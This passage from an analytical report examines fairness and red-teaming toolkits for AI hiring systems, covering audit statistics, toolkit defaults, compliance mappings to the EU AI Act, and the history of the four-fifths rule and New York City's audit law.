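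If the attack instead succeeded in 90% of runs against the less safe chatbots and only 10% against the safer ones, a single failed run would multiply the odds that a chatbot is the safer type by nine. With success rates of 90% and 85%, five failed runs in a row would multiply those odds by only 7.6. These rates are Kaur's illustrations, and no one has measured them for a real toolkit, but they show why a toolkit's attack success rate against one model is a poor measure of the toolkit's value.

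When every model eventually fails, measuring how long an attack takes can show improvements that a table of successes and failures would hide. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes tests in which the institute's experts got past every system's safeguards. But the time they needed to find a general-purpose jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase.

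A deployer can check its scan with a positive control, a case where the test should find a problem. The careers company could make a copy of its chatbot without the instructions that protect applicants' data and scan that copy first. If the weakened copy also passes, a pass for the real chatbot is very weak evidence that it protects the data.

### Passing a fairness audit by chance

Fairness audits have the same problem. Suppose 50 women and 50 men apply for a job, and the model has a 20% chance of advancing each person regardless of sex. On average it advances ten from each group, but the actual numbers vary. If it advances seven women and ten men, the impact ratio is 0.7, below the common threshold of 0.8.

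The probability that the model advances exactly k people from a group of 50 is C(50, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(50 − k), where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 50. Multiplying the probabilities for women and men gives the probability of each pair of results. Adding the probabilities of all pairs in which the lower number is less than 0.8 times the higher gives 56.5%. An audit would therefore flag this model more often than not, even though women and men have the same chance of advancing.

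The 56.5% figure depends on how the toolkit compares groups. By default, Fairlearn divides the lowest rate by the highest, so a gap in either direction can push the ratio below 0.8. Aequitas also catches gaps in both directions, with its range of 0.8 to 1.25. An AIF360 user who names men as the privileged group and checks only whether women's rate is below 0.8 of men's would flag the model half as often, 28.2% of the time. Larger groups lower the figure much more than the choice of tool does. With 500 people in each group, it falls from 56.5% to about 8%.

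A pass is weak evidence too. If the model advanced 20% of men and 14% of women, the true ratio would be 0.7, but an audit of 50 people from each group would still pass it, with a ratio of at least 0.8, about 30% of the time. The fair model passes 43.5% of the time, so a pass raises the odds that the model is fair by a factor of only about 1.5. That is not much more than the factor of 1.3 from 520 clean prompts at a failure rate of 0.1%.

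### What a confidence interval adds

A confidence interval would warn the reader about this. A standard method for ratios works on a logarithmic scale, where a and b are the numbers of people advanced from two groups of sizes n₁ and n₂:

interval = ratio × exp(±1.96 × √(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂))

When seven of 50 women and ten of 50 men receive the favorable outcome, the 95% interval for the ratio of their rates runs from 0.29 to 1.69. That range is compatible with severe bias against women, no bias, or substantial bias against men. *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (2018) derives a different interval, which is symmetric around the ratio and designed for large samples. On these numbers it would run from about 0.08 to 1.32. With groups this small, the choice of method changes the interval, but both intervals include 1, the ratio for equal treatment.

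Several toolkits can calculate this uncertainty. Fairlearn can optionally compute bootstrap intervals, including for the ratio. It divides the lower rate by the higher one in every redrawn sample, so the ratio's interval can never extend above 1, and with large groups it may exclude 1 even when the groups are equal. Fairlearn's guide warns that overlapping intervals for two groups do not prove that the groups are equal, and recommends using the width of the intervals to judge whether the audit needs more data.

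Besides the bootstrap-based EquiBoots, two other packages offer significance tests. FairLens' *Significance Tests* describes how to get an interval or a p-value by resampling the data. SolasAI's *solas_disparity.statistical_significance* offers bootstrapping and Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups. For seven women and ten men, Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.60, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 60% of the time.

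The US guideline behind the 0.8 threshold makes an exception for gaps that rest on small numbers and are not statistically significant. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) quotes the guideline, which also allows for evidence from a longer period when the numbers are too small to be reliable. The company could therefore pool ten hiring rounds, as long as the model and the mix of applicants stayed much the same. If it had advanced 70 of 500 women and 100 of 500 men across those rounds, the ratio would still be 0.7, but the interval would run from 0.53 to 0.93. That would be good evidence that the model advances women less often than men, though not that the true ratio is below 0.8.

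## How deployers adopt default settings and use them to show compliance

A company that knows how little a small audit proves can pool ten hiring rounds or ask for a confidence interval. But studies of users suggest that many people stop at what the toolkit gives them. If enough people do this, the default becomes a de facto standard, treated as required although no law or standards body has set it. Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* that fairness toolkits as a whole were already becoming a de facto standard.

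A default can also gain authority when a toolkit's maker groups its tests under the headings of a law or security framework, when a public body issues or recommends the toolkit, or when a law or technical standard prescribes a measure. Any of these can make a report look official, but only a law or standard changes what a company must do to comply.

### How people use fairness toolkits

Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh compared six open-source fairness toolkits with practitioners' needs in 2021. They held a focus group to learn which toolkits people knew, reviewed each toolkit's features, interviewed practitioners who had dealt with fairness problems, and surveyed a larger group to check the results. Thirunahari, in *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, lists the gaps they found. The toolkits were hard to learn and gave little guidance on choosing a metric. They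 gave users too much information or oversimplified complex results, and someone still had to explain the output to non-technical colleagues. Users also had trouble adapting the toolkits to a particular case and integrating them into existing software.

Lee and Singh warned that a badly designed toolkit could "engender false confidence in flawed algorithms". Their study is good evidence of what practitioners wanted in 2021, but how people describe their needs doesn't show what they do near a deadline.

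In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) watched eleven practitioners think aloud as they used the toolkits, and also ran a survey. Most participants copied code from the tutorials. Of the seven who had to predict a quantity, five changed the task to suit the toolkits.

That kind of change can hide the harm. Suppose the careers company's salary model predicts $52,000 for most women and $70,000 for most men. If an analyst converts the prediction to "above or below $50,000" to run a yes-or-no metric, nearly everyone falls in the "above" group and the metric no longer shows the gap. Eleven people are too few to show how common this is, and someone learning a toolkit in front of a researcher may copy more than someone who has used it for months.

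Balayn and colleagues gave 30 practitioners a hospital dataset and asked whether a model could predict which patients would be readmitted within 30 days. Twenty had already used Fairlearn or AIF360. The other ten had no practical experience with fairness methods, so they tried the task without a toolkit, took a tutorial on one, and then used it on a similar task.

Twelve of the 30 participants used the toolkit uncritically. They ran every available fairness metric without considering what each one meant, and accepted a model once it reached thresholds they had often picked arbitrarily. The group included six of the ten newcomers, four of the nine people with some experience and two of the 11 with the most. One participant said that for many companies fairness is "just a small checkbox".

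Participants who had discussed fairness with others were better at judging metrics. Seven had dealt with the research community and three with interdisciplinary teams, and all ten judged metrics by how well they suited the specific use. Half of those who had learned the metrics mainly from code looked at all of them without thinking about what they meant. The sample is small. The participants also volunteered, some through the toolkits' own chat channels, so they were probably more interested in fairness than the average developer.

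Balayn and colleagues found no notable difference between Fairlearn and AIF360 users in how they thought about harm. Participants often knew only one of the two toolkits and gave similar reasons for preferring it, such as compatibility with their existing code. Many deployers may therefore never compare toolkits and end up with the defaults of the first one they encounter. The two toolkits differ in their default reference groups and headline metrics, which can change the result.

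### What public code shows

Interviews depend on what people say or do in front of a researcher, so two teams studied code on GitHub instead. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) covers 204 repositories, drawn from 1,885 candidates, that actually used at least one of 13 fairness libraries. About 71% of these were for learning or exploration, such as tutorials. The rest addressed practical problems, including a project that used Aequitas to look for bias in predictions about which HIV patients would stay in care. Developers mostly measured gaps between groups, and much less often checked subgroups or whether similar individuals got similar results.

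Das and colleagues reproduce code that misuses a metric from AIF360. It subtracts 0.5 from the toolkit's ratio of selection rates and keeps the absolute value. Equal selection rates give a ratio of 1 and therefore a score of 0.5, while a group selected half as often as the other gets a score of 0, which looks perfect. The same code records the average odds difference, the AIF360 metric in which two gaps can cancel. The code comes from a single project, apparently a student's, but anyone who copies it will get numbers that look like a normal audit.

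Cannavale, Voria and colleagues used a stricter definition of practical use in *Fairness Set and Forgotten*. In March 2025 they searched for code that imported any of seven fairness toolkits, including AIF360, Fairlearn and Aequitas, and classified the 1,096 repositories they found by hand. Of these, 275 reproduced research papers and 258 were academic or teaching material. Only 31 developed or applied a particular model, and 20 remained after the team removed copies and unused imports.

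In the latest versions of those 20 projects, 99 of the 106 toolkit calls measured or displayed bias, and seven were meant to reduce it. Fairlearn's metrics module accounted for 50 of the calls. Developers usually added the measurements early and then left them unchanged, a pattern the researchers call "set-and-forget". An audit doesn't have to reduce the bias it measures, but the model and the applicants can change while the way bias is measured stays the same.

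The 20 projects may not represent practical work well. Ten of them were started and last changed between September and December 2024, and two of those have a course code in their names, so several look like coursework. Five forecast energy use, share prices or air quality, where it is hard to see which groups of people an audit would compare.

The evidence for "set-and-forget" is also weaker than it looks. Cannavale and colleagues report that the measuring code typically lasted about 620 days, but only one of the 20 projects they list has more than 620 days between its first and last change. That project is KServe, a widely used platform for running models. Either most of the measurements came from KServe, or the researchers kept counting after work on the other projects had stopped. Unchanged code in an abandoned project is little evidence of how developers maintain an active one.

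Neither team could see private code, where most deployers do their testing. A bank might run Fairlearn every week under a strict internal policy, use its own metrics and need no toolkit, or have copied a tutorial in 2021 and never revisited it. Public repositories cannot show which is typical. Together, the studies support the narrower conclusion that people often use fairness metrics without a clear reason for choosing them, and that inexperienced users are the most likely to do so.

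### Tests filed under the name of a law

Copying default settings mostly affects the person running the test, while a framework mapping affects the people who read the report, because it turns a list of failed prompts into a table of legal or security requirements. Webster advertises the mapping as an advantage of promptfoo over garak. Promptfoo maps its results to four frameworks and produces reports that a company can share.

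The frameworks differ widely. OWASP, a non-profit security organization, publishes a list of the ten main security risks in applications that use language models. MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary guidance for organizations on managing AI risks, while the EU AI Act is a law.

Mapping test results to OWASP's list makes sense for some entries, such as prompt injection, because an attack prompt can directly show that a chatbot is vulnerable. Supply-chain risks on the list, such as a tampered model or software component, are much harder to find by sending messages to the finished chatbot. A report with a row for every entry can therefore make coverage look more even than it is.

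The mapping to the EU AI Act is less convincing. Promptfoo's *EU AI Act* page gives a short command for each of 14 categories, six for practices it lists as prohibited and eight for high-risk uses. Each command runs a few of the tool's plugins, which are modules that each generate one type of attack.

| Category | What the short command tests |
|---|---|
| Employment | Impersonation, leaks of personal data, overreliance |
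| Education | Misinformation, hallucination, overreliance |
| Essential services, including credit | Leaks of personal data (two plugins), actions beyond the system's authority |
| Biometric identification | Leaks of personal data (two plugins), privacy violations |
| Sorting people by biometric data | The same three plugins |
| Live biometric identification by police | The same three plugins |

A company that screens applicants would naturally pick the employment command. Its three plugins test whether the company's system impersonates people, reveals candidates' details or encourages users to rely on it too much. None of them tests for bias, so the company would not learn whether the system treats women and men differently. The commands for education and essential services have the same gap, although unequal treatment is an obvious danger in school admissions and lending. Users can add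 other plugins, but the command's name doesn't suggest that they need to.

The biometric rows rely on asking a language model for someone's personal data, which cannot show whether the police may scan a crowd's faces. That depends on what system they use, where they use it and for what purpose. For the high-risk category, Promptfoo tells users to describe the biometric functions they want to test, which would help if the application has any.

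The 14 categories use only 15 plugins, although Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* counts 157 in the tool. One plugin, which sends direct requests for personal data, appears in nine of the categories. A chatbot that leaks one address could therefore seem to have problems in nine areas of the law, and fixing that leak could seem to improve all nine.

The mapping also gets some of the law wrong. It lists biometric identification from recorded footage as prohibited, but the Act treats this as high-risk and allows it under conditions. The mapping also leaves out the ban on inferring people's emotions at work, which would matter to a company that analyses applicants' expressions in video interviews.

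Promptfoo's page states that compliance also requires technical documentation, human oversight, incident reporting and other measures that a scan cannot provide. But it also offers a command for "complete EU AI Act compliance testing", and someone who sees only the finished report may never read about those other requirements. A better option, which Promptfoo describes elsewhere, is for the deployer to write its own rule, so that the test at least covers behaviour the deployer has thought about. For example, the rule could forbid a chatbot from giving users a social score or guessing whether they will commit a crime.

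Other tools also issue compliance verdicts. DTX's *AI Compliance & Risk Frameworks* describes reports that mark each part of the NIST framework PASS or FAIL based on plugin results. Its sample report passes "Measure 1.1", which covers how an organization chooses methods for measuring its most important risks, and fails "Measure 2.1", which covers whether it documents its test sets and tools. A chatbot that resisted every attack could therefore pass Measure 2.1 even if its owner had documented nothing. The same page describes the EU AI Act as a legislative proposal, although it became law in 2024.

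The EU AI Act Compliance Kit's *EU AI Act Guide (Toolkit Mapping)* handles missing information more carefully, with a policy of marking an article of the Act "not assessed" when evidence is missing. The other possible ratings are compliant, non-compliant and partial. The guide includes a disclaimer that the mapping is technical and not legal advice. Authorities do not have to accept a "compliant" rating from the software.

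A mapping between requirements and tests is still useful as an index. A lawyer who wants to know what the company has done about personal data can use it to find the relevant tests. But the company makes a mistake if it takes a passed test as proof that it has met the requirement.

### Toolkits from public bodies

A government's backing gives a toolkit's defaults more weight than a vendor's mapping could. Singapore has gone furthest in backing toolkits this way. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority launched AI Verify in 2022 and made it open source in 2023. It combines software tests of fairness, robustness and explainability with questions about how the company manages its system. Moonshot, which followed in 2024, tests language models with benchmarks and red-teaming.

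The Singaporean authority presented AI Verify as a voluntary way for companies to back up their own claims. It said the toolkit does not set ethical standards and that passing its tests does not guarantee a system is free of risk or bias. An AI Verify report can help a customer or regulator ask better questions, but it was not meant to serve as official approval of the system.

The American and British toolkits leave more to the user. NIST's Dioptra is a testbed for measuring how attacks affect a model's performance. Inspect users can run tests from the UK's AI Security Institute or other contributors, or supply their own. A company that says it "used Inspect" tells readers very little unless it also names the tests and the judge and reports the results.

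Neither NIST nor the institute regulates companies that deploy AI. The institute, a government agency that tests models before release, has said that its evaluations are not comprehensive and do not declare a system safe. A deployer that runs the same software therefore has no good reason to claim that its own results show a system is safe.

Public backing does not guarantee that a measure is suitable. In 2023 the World Privacy Forum, a US research group, reviewed 18 AI governance tools, mostly guidance, frameworks and scoring systems from governments and international organizations. Seven of the 18 mentioned, recommended or included at least one of three measures the group considered faulty. One was the four-fifths threshold, which some tools had taken out of its original setting in US employment. The other two, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input contributed to a model's decision,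 and their explanations can mislead people about how the model works.

The figure needs careful reading, because a guide that mentions SHAP as one option does less harm than one that requires it. The review also covered 18 tools that the group selected, so it does not give a rate for all government guidance. But it shows how a measure can spread without anyone checking whether it suits the new setting. A company that finds the same threshold in a toolkit, an official catalogue and a consultant's checklist may think three experts have approved it, when the catalogue may have copied it from the toolkit and the checklist from the catalogue.

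### What the EU AI Act requires

A measure has the most authority when a law or recognized technical standard includes it. New York City's law on automated hiring tools, for example, requires audits to report impact ratios. The EU AI Act requires testing but does not specify the metrics, and most of its duties concerning hiring are not yet in force.

| Duty | Who it applies to | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
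| Not using AI for prohibited practices | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 |
| Adversarial testing of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of those models | 2 August 2025 |
| High-risk duties for standalone systems, including hiring | Mainly providers, with separate duties for deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI built into regulated products | The same | 2 August 2028 |

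The duties for hiring systems, which are classed as high-risk, were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, changed that date. According to National Law Review, the amendment came into force on 27 July 2026. Compliance pages written before then may still give the old date.

The Act makes the provider responsible for most of the testing. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The careers company is only a deployer if it bought its scoring model, but also a provider if it built the model for its own use. The chatbot that answers questions about pay and deadlines is probably not high-risk, because it does not help choose between applicants.

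Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. Article 15 requires these systems to have suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model fail. A summary by Airia, which markets AI security services, misattributes the robustness requirement to Article 9.

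Article 9, on risk management, contains the rule that matters most for defaults. The provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds that it has defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. A toolkit's default easily meets the first condition, because the toolkit's makers defined it before the company ran the test. But a company that cannot explain why it used demographic parity, for example, would struggle to show that the metric suits the system's purpose.

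The provider must also describe in its technical documentation the metrics it used to measure potentially discriminatory effects. None of these provisions specifies a fairness metric, a pass mark or a toolkit. A report from AIF360 or promptfoo could be part of the evidence of compliance, but the Act does not make it sufficient.

The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and make sure that any input data they control is relevant and representative. It does not require them to run a yearly bias audit with a particular metric. Equality law still applies to them, so a deployer that finds a large gap between women and men cannot ignore it on the grounds that the AI Act gave the testing duty to someone else.

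The duty closest to red-teaming is in Article 55, which covers the most powerful general-purpose models. Their developers must evaluate them with standardized, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, and must conduct and document adversarial testing. This applies to a company such as OpenAI, not to a business that puts a chatbot on its careers page. A vendor that cites Article 55 to sell red-teaming to ordinary deployers is citing a duty that doesn't apply to them.

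Technical standards are meant to fill in the missing detail. Data Protection Report (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standardization committee time to publish them. Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it meets the matching requirements unless evidence shows otherwise. Companies may comply in another way, but they must then demonstrate compliance themselves.

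One of the drafts, prEN 18283, covers managing bias. Drafts can change and carry no presumption of conformity, so a claim that a toolkit agrees with one is only a prediction about the final standard. If the final standard named one metric and one threshold, toolkit makers would probably show that metric first and most companies would check nothing else. If it required companies to justify their choice, compliance would be harder to check, but an unsuitable metric would be less likely to pass. A middle course would be to require a small set of results, such as selection rates, both error rates and the size of each group, without setting a single pass mark.

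The Omnibus also makes it easier to use the group data that a fairness audit needs. EU data protection law restricts the use of data on characteristics such as ethnicity and disability, but the original Act let providers of high-risk systems use it in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus extends the legal basis for this processing. The change allows some audits that a cautious legal department might have refused.

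### The case for shared defaults

Even a crude default test can be useful, because it can prompt deployers to ask questions and for many of them the alternative is no test at all. Before the tutorial, the newcomers in the study by Balayn and colleagues did not naturally think about fairness when they built a model. Afterwards they discussed whether its outputs might be unfair, compared metrics and looked for remedies. One said that a "quick and easy" check could reveal something they had not thought of. Participants also gave much of the credit to the interviewers' questions, so the toolkit was probably not the only cause.

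Defaults also save deployers work. Das and colleagues collected 4,212 issue reports and comments from the public pages of fairness libraries and found that users struggled with installation, with bugs and with what fairness meant in their case. A small company that had to solve all these problems before its first test might give up. More experienced users in the Balayn study said toolkits saved them time and helped them explain fairness to colleagues who could not code.

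The strongest argument for a shared default metric that everyone must report is that it lets buyers compare suppliers. A buyer cannot compare ten suppliers of hiring software if each chooses its own metric. A required default also stops suppliers from trying several metrics and publishing only the one that looks best. Without it, a supplier in the earlier example with equal error rates could truthfully advertise an equalized odds difference of 0 and leave out an impact ratio of 0.64.

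But suppliers can also tune a model to score well on a measure they know in advance. Das and colleagues describe a method in the EthicML library that aims for demographic parity by randomly flipping some of a model's decisions. Suppose the careers company tries something similar on its original 200 applicants, where the model advanced 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men. It also advances ten of the 60 rejected women, chosen at random. On average, three or four of the ten will be suitable.

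| Average result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity difference (Fairlearn) | 0.10 | 0 |
| Average odds difference (AIF360) | −0.10 | 0 |
| Equalized odds difference (Fairlearn) | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Precision for women | 75% | 67% |
| Precision for men | 80% | 80% |

Two common metrics now show a perfect score, although the company has learned nothing more about any of the women. It still rejects suitable women more often than suitable men, and it now advances unsuitable women more often than unsuitable men. The equalized odds difference has shrunk but is still above zero. Requiring all of these figures would make the trick much easier to see than requiring only the first two.

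Shared defaults therefore work better as a minimum than as a pass mark. Every company would report the same few figures from a named version of the software, so the results would be easy to compare. Each would then add tests suited to its own use, and record its reasons and thresholds before seeing the results. The careers company, for example, might measure the scoring model's true positive rates by sex and try to extract another applicant's address from the chatbot.

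## How the four-fifths threshold spread from US guidance to software and hiring audits

The four-fifths threshold, the best-known pass mark in fairness testing, flags an impact ratio below 0.8. US agencies introduced it as a rough guide to which employers' hiring practices deserved a closer look. Several toolkits now suggest it for any kind of decision. Researchers also use it to interpret the bias audits that New York City requires of some employers, although the city's law sets no threshold.

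### The 1978 rule and its exceptions

The threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978: the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Labor Department, the Justice Department and the Civil Service Commission. If a race, sex or ethnic group has a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies will "generally" regard this as evidence of adverse impact.

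The same paragraph of the Guidelines makes exceptions in both directions. A ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small, as described earlier, or if a special recruiting drive brought in unusual applicants. A ratio above 0.8 may still count as adverse impact if the gap is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying.

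Without the exceptions, the threshold would pass some gaps that are stronger evidence of a real difference than ones it flags. If a large employer advances 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women, the impact ratio is 0.9, which passes, although chance would almost never produce such a gap. The earlier audit in which seven women and ten men advanced fails, although chance often produces a gap of that size.

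Courts apply a longer test than the four-fifths threshold. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination, including some practices that look neutral but have a disparate impact, meaning they harm one group more than another. The person suing must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

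An impact ratio is relevant only to the first step. Even there, judges give more weight to significance tests, such as the chi-squared test and Fisher's exact test, because their results are more consistent, as Elizabeth Anne Watkins, Michael McKenna and Jiahao Chen explain in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*. A low ratio is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact. The EEOC itself has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb", as quoted in *Auditing the Audits* by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues.

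Courts also have to decide whom to compare, whereas a toolkit compares whoever is in the data it is given. Watkins and colleagues give the example of a claim that women are under-represented among firefighters serving Brooklyn. The right comparison might be with the population of Brooklyn or of the whole city, and some real claims have failed because the comparison population was too broad.

### What the federal government has withdrawn

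The federal government turned against disparate-impact liability in 2025. Executive Order 14281, quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), aims to eliminate it "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The EEOC also decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected to the change, citing the biases that AI hiring tools can contain.

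Justice Department lawyers went further on 9 June 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make race-based decisions to avoid being sued. The lawyers would allow liability only where a disparity points to likely intentional discrimination. Much of their criticism concerns the studies employers must carry out to justify a selection procedure. Each type of study has between 19 and 34 "essential" documentation requirements. The lawyers do not discuss the four-fifths threshold, and acknowledge that the Guidelines were still in effect.

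The opinion binds the executive branch but not the courts, as CWC's *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines* explains. Federal agencies soon acted on the new policy. The Office of Personnel Management, successor to the Civil Service Commission, announced that it removed the Guidelines from the federal government's hiring rules in July. The Labor Department withdrew its regulations for federal contractors from 26 October, according to OFCCP's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations*. These included the contractor version of the Guidelines. When the change was proposed, Satterwhite, writing for the employment consultancy DCI, noted that it would not affect the EEOC's version.

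The EEOC planned to rescind its version of the Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). By October it had sent the proposal to the White House for review, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported. The EEOC seems not to have issued a final rule by 5 December, so its Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, are apparently still in force.

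Rescinding the guidelines would not repeal Title VII. Private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring disparate-impact cases. Employers would lose an officially recognized method of defending a selection procedure, and National Law Review warns them not to discard records they might need in court. The threshold would lose most of its original purpose, which was to show employers when federal officials might become suspicious, because the EEOC has stopped investigating disparate-impact cases.

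A company that adjusts decisions until its ratio reaches 0.8 could also create a new legal problem. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others. The Supreme Court ruled that this was itself discrimination, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for thinking it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel takes the broader view that even a neutral-looking change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. A low ratio is a good reason to investigate the model, but does not by itself justify choosing people by group.

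### How the rule became a formula

Watkins and colleagues traced the changes in wording that turned the agencies' guidance into a software metric.

| In the Guidelines | In the metric | What the change removes |
|---|---|---|
| A low ratio is generally evidence of adverse impact | A low ratio defines disparate impact | The exceptions, the employer's defence and the court's judgement |
| Selection for a job | Any favourable outcome | The employment setting |
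| Each race, sex or ethnic group | Two groups | Differences among the people pooled into one group |
| Comparison with the highest rate | Comparison with the majority's rate | Cases where a minority does best |

The final version appeared in a 2015 paper by Michael Feldman and colleagues. It labels a dataset as having disparate impact if:

minority's rate of favourable outcomes ÷ majority's rate of favourable outcomes ≤ 0.8

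The formula's "≤" sign also differs from the original rule, which flags only ratios below four-fifths. The formula would flag the first hiring example, which had a ratio of exactly 0.8, but the Guidelines would not.

The other changes matter more. In an earlier example, the model advanced 50% of white applicants, 65% of Asian applicants and 35% of Black applicants. The Guidelines compare each group with the one that has the highest rate, here Asian applicants. The ratio is 0.77 for white applicants and 0.54 for Black applicants, both below the 0.8 threshold. The formula pools Asian and Black applicants and compares them with white applicants, which gives a ratio of 1 and hides the problem, as pooling did for the AIF360 user.

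The result also depends on which outcome the user calls favourable. If a model advances 98% of men and 92% of women, the ratio of the selection rates is 0.94, well above the four-fifths threshold. But the model rejects 2% of men and 8% of women, so women are four times as likely to be rejected. In hiring, selection is usually the obvious favourable outcome, but the choice may be less obvious when a model decides who gets an extra visit from a social worker.

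Watkins and colleagues suggest partly fixing the formula by dividing the lower rate by the higher one, so it no longer matters which group the user names first. They also express this as a range of acceptable ratios, but their equation sets the upper limit at 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 5. It should be 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, as it is elsewhere in the paper. The change doesn't fix the legal problem, and they want researchers to stop calling the metric "disparate impact". A new name would make false legal claims less likely, although users would still need a reason for choosing 0.8.

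### Which toolkits suggested the threshold

In February 2022 they checked seven fairness tools, and six suggested an 80% threshold. The table shows the four with public download counts.

| Toolkit | Name for the ratio | Suggested 80% threshold | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | Selection rate ratio | No | 391,898 |
| AIF360 | Disparate impact ratio | Yes | 178,736 |
| Aequitas | Impact parity | Yes, and for other metrics | 83,750 |
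| Audit-AI | 4/5 test | Yes | 21,159 |

Audit-AI came from pymetrics, a company that sold hiring assessments. The tool's introductory page described 0.8 as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC", though the threshold is only a rule of thumb. The page also recommended the rule outside employment without warning that different rules might apply.

AIF360 showed the threshold in its web demo. A tutorial on medical spending applied the threshold, originally a convention for screening employers, to predictions of how much medical care people use. It said that a fair classifier should typically satisfy 1 − min(ratio, 1 ÷ ratio) < 0.2, which keeps the ratio between 0.8 and 1.25.

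Aequitas extended the threshold furthest, applying it to measures such as the false positive rate. Its documentation justified the band of 0.8 to 1.25 described earlier as "inline with the 80 percent rule". The Guidelines compare selection rates, so they do not support a limit on false positives. A company might still choose 0.8 for false positives, but it would need to justify the choice by the harm they cause.

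Fairlearn suggested no threshold, and its documentation included a warning about the "portability trap" of moving a method into a setting it was not designed for. But Watkins and colleagues mention in a footnote a data scientist who, after failing to find a threshold in Fairlearn, found 80% in AIF360 and used it. This is only one case, but it shows why leaving out a default may not be enough. Someone who has to write "pass" or "fail" in a report will look for a number elsewhere, so a toolkit that omits the threshold could usefully explain how to choose one.

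The paper cites more than 600,000 downloads as a sign of how far improper legal claims could spread. That exaggerates the problem, because Fairlearn accounts for about 58% of the downloads in the table. The other three had fewer than 300,000 combined, and a download does not show that anybody used the threshold.

### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. Employers and employment agencies that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias no more than a year before they use it. They must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates or employees. If the careers company hired in New York, its scoring model would probably need an audit, because recruiters read only the applications above a cutoff. The chatbot would not need one, because it doesn't assess anyone.

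The audit must cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but it does not have to cover age, disability or pregnancy. For a tool that selects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate among the groups.

Some tools give scores instead. For these, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above the median for the whole sample. The impact ratio is the group's scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

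An impact ratio calculated at the median score can miss a gap at the cutoff an employer uses. Suppose a model scores 100 men and 100 women, and 52 of the men and 48 of the women are above the median. The impact ratio for women is 0.92. If the company interviews only the 20 people with the highest scores, and 14 of them are men, the selection rates are 14% and 6% and the ratio is 0.43. The company could publish the first ratio and comply with the law. Neither ratio would show whether the model had picked suitable people, because impact ratios don't measure the error rates discussed earlier.

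Auditors may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Gerchick and colleagues found that this often excluded Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander, American Indian and Alaska Native applicants. The rule is a poor safeguard against small samples because it depends on a group's share of the data rather than its size. An auditor can omit a group of 199 from an audit of 10,000 people, even though that group is large enough to provide useful evidence, but cannot omit a group of two from an audit of 100.

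The race and sex categories come from the EEO-1, a workforce report that larger private employers file with the federal government. In July 2026, the EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing the report. If it does, New York could keep the same categories, but its audit rules would refer to a form that employers no longer file.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so it does not stop an employer from publishing a ratio of 0.5 and continuing to use the tool. A separate city law, enforced by the Commission on Human Rights, covers discrimination.

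### What the published audits show

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for these audits. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports from 31 organizations, including about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The reports contained 116 audits, counting each combination of tool and job separately.

The researchers themselves compared the results with the four-fifths threshold and found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, so an employer that compared only men and women overall would have missed them.

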